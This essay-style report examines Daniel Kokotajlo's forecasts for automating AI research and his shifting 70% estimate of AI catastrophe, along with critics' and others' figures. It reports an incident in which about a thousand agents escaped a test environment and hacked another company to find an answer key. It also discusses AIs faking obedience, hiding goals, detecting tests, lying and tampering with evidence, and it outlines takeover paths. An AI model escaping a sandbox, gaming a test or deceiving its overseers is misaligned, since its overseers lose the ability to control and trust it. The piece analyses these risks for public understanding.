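| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date the simple calculation gives because he relied on the full model, in which uplift grows faster as AI takes over more of the work.

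One reader of the AI Futures Project post questioned the whole approach, arguing that making human programmers much faster is different from not needing them. Someone defended it in a reply, saying that AIs are gradually taking over more of the coding and will eventually do all of it. That is plausible, but the last few tasks could take much longer than the trend suggests.

The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo wrote that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in advance. But he chose the inputs for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

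### Full automation of AI research and Erdil's doubts

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee he would guess that AI companies have "about 50% chance by end of 2028" of automating the whole research process. This fits his August median of December 2028.

Two months later, Kokotajlo gave an earlier date in a discussion with Ege Erdil hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). He called full automation "slightly more likely than not in 2027", but said it might take until 2028 or 2029. Taken literally, that moves his 50% point about a year earlier, though an offhand remark deserves less weight than a written forecast. Patel wrote in his introduction that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which is a much stronger claim.

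Erdil, who had the longest timeline in the 2023 debate and now works at Google DeepMind, mainly doubts that automation would lead to a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies would have a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, but better AIs would use both so much more efficiently that they produced still better AIs, and so on. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence in this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo, who gives it more than 50%, expects progress to accelerate dramatically after automation and weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to "melt away".

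Erdil has also moved his dates much earlier. Patel gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, whereas in 2023 Erdil thought AI was 40 years from being able to do nearly all remote jobs.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gives Erdil some support. The team tested whether better research judgement alone, with no extra computing power, could keep speeding up progress once AI research was fully automated. With Lifland's median inputs it couldn't, because each doubling of the speedup took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations. Kokotajlo assumes considerably faster improvement in AI's research judgement than Lifland does, and Lifland calls this rate of improvement by far the most important input for what happens after automation. The team estimated the rate from how quickly AIs had gone from weak to strong human performance on other tasks,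 which is thin evidence for a probability above 50%.

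## The 70% estimate of catastrophe

Kokotajlo was using the 70% figure about a year before Roose reported it, and a podcast was still advertising it in July 2026. The outcome it refers to has varied between statements. Since mid-2026 he has often described the risk in words instead of giving a number, and made it conditional on AI companies continuing to race each other.

### Statements of the figure, 2023 to 2026

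In an online discussion around mid-2023, Kokotajlo wrote that he thought "AI doom" was 70% likely, and that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. Another participant remembered his figure as 85% and asked why it had dropped. He replied that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had publicly expressed worry, that the public and elites had responded to warnings better than he expected, and that the big AI companies now openly said superintelligence might kill everyone.

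He seems to have used "doom" to mean that an AI with the wrong goals takes over the world. He agreed with a critic that such an AI might plausibly not kill people, but thought a takeover would still be very bad in expectation. So his 70% estimate at the time was not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

He also explained the other 30%. About a third of his hope (roughly 10 percentage points) was that developers would find a simple goal to train into AIs, such as honesty, and that it would work. The rest (roughly 20 points) was that people would agree to hold off building the dangerous kinds of AI for several years. This is probably the closest he has come to deriving the 70% estimate.

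Roose's 2024 wording covered lesser catastrophes as well as extinction and included no deadline or condition. In 2025 Kokotajlo made his case through AI 2027, which has one ending where AIs kill everyone and another where a small group of people holds extreme power.

On 24 March 2026 he appeared on the American comedy programme The Daily Show. The episode listing on TheTVDB (2026), a television database, says he told Ronny Chieng why he thinks current AI poses a real extinction threat. Three days later, gentic.news' *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026) described "a recent interview", probably the same one. Asked "All humans dead?", he reportedly answered, "Correct. Extinction." Extinction is a narrower outcome than those he described in 2023 and 2024.

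The article also attached a deadline, "within approximately five years" in the text and "by 2029" in the headline. These don't match, since five years from March 2026 is 2031. The exchange the article quotes contains no date. The article is AI-generated, relies on a social media post and gets the month of the 2024 open letter wrong.

The 2029 deadline also conflicts with Kokotajlo's own forecasts. In January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030, and in April it was about mid-2029. If AI needs to reach that level before it can wipe out humanity, he could not consistently have given extinction a 70% chance by 2029 while giving AGI only about 50%. A 2031 deadline is less obviously wrong, but for the 70% estimate to hold, almost every future with AGI by then would have to end in extinction very quickly.

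In July the figure appeared again in the listing for a podcast episode, The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The episode's title gives a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", while its description gives a 70% chance that AI leads to human extinction. These are different claims, and both are the podcast's publicity, not quotations from Kokotajlo.

His later statements in 2026, which the table includes, are more careful about conditions.

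| Date | Probability | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About mid-2023 | 70% | AI takeover, possibly without extinction | None | None |
| June 2024 | 70% | Destruction of humanity or catastrophic harm | None | None |
| March 2026 | 70% | Extinction | 2029 or 2031, according to gentic.news | None |
| Mid-July 2026 | 70% | "Going horribly wrong" or extinction | None | None |
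| Late July 2026 | More likely than not | AIs turn on people | None | Current conditions continue |
| August 2026 | "Most likely" | People lose control of AI | None | Companies race to superintelligence by automating research |
| November 2026 | "Probably" | Misaligned AIs are in charge | A couple of years | Companies don't slow down substantially |

### Why he expects people to lose control

The argument starts with a race to superintelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to reach by automating their own research. In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo said that AIs already write almost all the code at companies like these, and that the companies are beginning to train them to do the rest of the research. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he expects companies to automate AI research before other work, such as law. Most people would still be doing their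 usual jobs while AIs became superintelligent inside a few companies.

Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend, which is known as the alignment problem. Developers train a modern AI on tasks rather than coding its goals directly, and it develops whatever goals the training produces. When Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, asked where unwanted goals would come from, Kokotajlo compared AIs to call centre workers, who seem to want to solve your problem but may care more about whatever determines their pay. Similarly, an AI graded on how impressive its research looks, and given a little honesty training, might learn to care about research success and appearing to be good.

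His main real-world example is from July 2026, when a swarm of about a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a separate AI company, to find an answer key. Kokotajlo told the senators that the AIs knew this was outside their task. They had apparently received some alignment training, and their scores on alignment tests looked reasonable. The incident is good evidence that current training is unreliable, but weaker evidence that future AIs will want to take over, because cheating on a test is a much narrower aim.

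A more capable AI with the wrong goals might also hide them. AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good goals. Researchers have learned a lot by reading models' chains of thought, but Kokotajlo thinks this is becoming less useful. He also expects AIs to become superhuman hackers, which could let them tamper with the evidence.

Hidden goals become much more dangerous once AIs build their own successors. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, about a chain of trust in which each generation of AI aligns the next. He objected that it fails at the first step because today's AIs are not aligned. People would depend on AI-written explanations of what was happening, and the AIs could pretend to be obedient until they had enough real power to stop.

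His last premise is that there won't be enough time. He is more pessimistic about the schedule than about whether alignment can be solved. In an interview recorded in late July, he said that a few months would probably be too short to solve it, since developers might have to stop several times and redo some training with a different design. He thought a decade probably wouldn't be enough either if only humans did the research. But he found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years.

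The time premise is hard to test in advance. Kokotajlo told Douthat it was good that AIs were already lying in small ways, because companies had a couple of years to look for a lasting fix. He worried that they would find a patch that only hid the problem. Someone who thinks fixes for small failures will also work on much smarter AIs can accept most of his argument and still reach a far lower probability of catastrophe.

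### From loss of control to extinction

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, so extinction requires a further argument. In 2023 Kokotajlo suggested that AIs could gain power through persuasion, hacking and perhaps warfare, which might take several years. Once AIs and robots did all the useful economic and military work, keeping people alive would serve no practical purpose, so people would survive only if the AIs specifically cared about them.

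The critic he was answering doubted that an AI could talk generals into a war at short notice through intelligence alone. Douthat similarly said that an AI slightly better than an advertising agency could not control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that one has to ask how much real power each ability would bring. His scenario, AI 2027, also depends less on brilliant manipulation than it first appears to, because governments and companies in it willingly hand power to AIs to keep up with China.

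Kokotajlo and Erdil had a main disagreement in their November discussion about whether powerful AIs would care about people. Patel, the host, summarised it as how well AIs would treat humans if they vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. They also discussed whether AIs would become less nice as they gained power.

On Kokotajlo's argument, the friendliness of today's AIs is weak evidence that they are aligned, since a misaligned AI that knew people were watching would also act nicely. But if today's AIs were openly hostile, he would surely treat that as support for his view, so their friendliness has to count at least slightly against it, and the dispute is over how much.

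### AI 2040: Plan A and the conditional risk

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out what Kokotajlo's team thinks governments should do. Its main proposal, "Plan A", is a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the US and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Neither country would have to trust the other, because new AI chips would go only to data centres that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the team thinks inspectors could also find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. In the mid-2030s both countries would pause AI development once AIs were about as good as top human experts, keep those AIs under heavy guard and put them to work on alignment. If the deal broke down, either government could use kill switches to destroy the data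 centres built since it began, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power.

This is meant to undermine several steps of the argument by removing the race, making hidden problems easier for outsiders to find and providing more time. The team gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. In the August interview, Lawfare's host read out updated odds, which had risen from 15% to 18% for Plan A and fallen from 30% to 20% for "Plan D", in which companies race as fast as possible. The remaining probability covers options such as a short unilateral slowdown, sabotage of China's AI programme or a complete shutdown.

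Even with Plan A, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. One can combine this with the older figure to get a rough idea of the risk without Plan A. The calculation is illustrative, and assumes that his overall estimate is still 70% and covers the same outcome as the 15%. If *p* is the chance of Plan A and *x* is the risk without it, then:

0.70 = 0.15*p* + *x*(1 − *p*)

If the chance of Plan A (*p*) is 5%, the risk of catastrophe without it (*x*) is about 73%. With *p* at 18%, *x* is about 82%, and with *p* at 20%, it is about 84%. If *x* stays at 82% but *p* rises from 18% to 50%, the overall risk falls from 70% to just under 50%. The risk falls even though nothing about the AIs has changed, because a good part of any p(doom) is a forecast about politics.

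The 15% itself may be too low. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone apparently writing for the team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50%. If the 15% includes those failures, a failed deal carries at most a 30% risk of catastrophe, far below 73% to 84%. Kill switches and several extra years of alignment research might explain some of that difference. Otherwise, the 15% must apply mainly to deals that hold. Another commenter thought Plan A would fail even if everyone kept to it, because no political order could control millions of genius-level AIs.

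In November, Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think "we will probably all be dead in a couple years", but that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in that time unless the companies slow down substantially. As an example of a large slowdown, he had told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic could each cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research and development from around half to 10%.

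### Other people's estimates

Most published figures are lower than Kokotajlo's, though they are rarely estimates of the same thing. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a warning from a researcher at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* specified that the estimate was for the next 10 years. Kokotajlo's 70% had no deadline in 2024 and covered a broader outcome. "More than 10%" is also only a minimum, so the two researchers' views could be closer than the difference between their figures implies.

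Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That is close to Kokotajlo's concern, but the warning doesn't include a probability, and "meaningful" could describe 5% or 50%.

Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe* puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% among experts more broadly. A minority of high answers pulls the mean above the median. A commenter on the AI 2040 announcement gave a 98% chance of extinction or loss of human control if the major AI companies carry on as they are.

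One participant in the 2023 discussion put doom at 20% to 30%, compared with Kokotajlo's 70%. This person also expected disaster if people made only small efforts to prevent it, but thought the real efforts would be substantial. Moving from 20% to 70% takes evidence about nine times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. That is a large gap, but two people who agree about the technology could easily differ this much because they expect different things from governments and companies.

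### Objections to the number

The 70% is Kokotajlo's judgement and doesn't come from a published model. The AI Futures Project does have models for its dates, which critics can run and correct. In 2023 Kokotajlo called his views on timelines extremely well thought through, but his p(doom) "much more uncertain and unstable". The estimate is sensitive to the rough breakdown he gave then, in which 20 percentage points of his hope depended on coordination. If that part were 40 points, the chance of doom would be 50%.

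His timelines should also affect the estimate. He wrote in the same discussion that he would be much more optimistic if he expected AGI later. His median AGI date then moved about three years later between 2023 and January 2026, but people were still citing 70% in March 2026. Bad news elsewhere may have offset the extra time. It is at least as likely that he used 70% as a round number for "probably, but I could be wrong" and never meant it to reflect changes of a few points.

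The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in 2024, arguing that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from millions of past cases, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable data or theory for estimating the risk of AI takeover, so a precise figure can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

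That is a strong objection to treating 70% as meaningfully different from 60% or 80%. It weakens Kokotajlo's policy advice less, because the advice doesn't need such precision. He told Lawfare that other people put the chance of losing control at only 10%, and that "even 10% is pretty scary". But the size of the risk still matters when the remedy would require large sacrifices. Someone who puts it at 10% might support more safety testing and inspections but reject a decade-long slowdown, which is much easier to justify at 70%.
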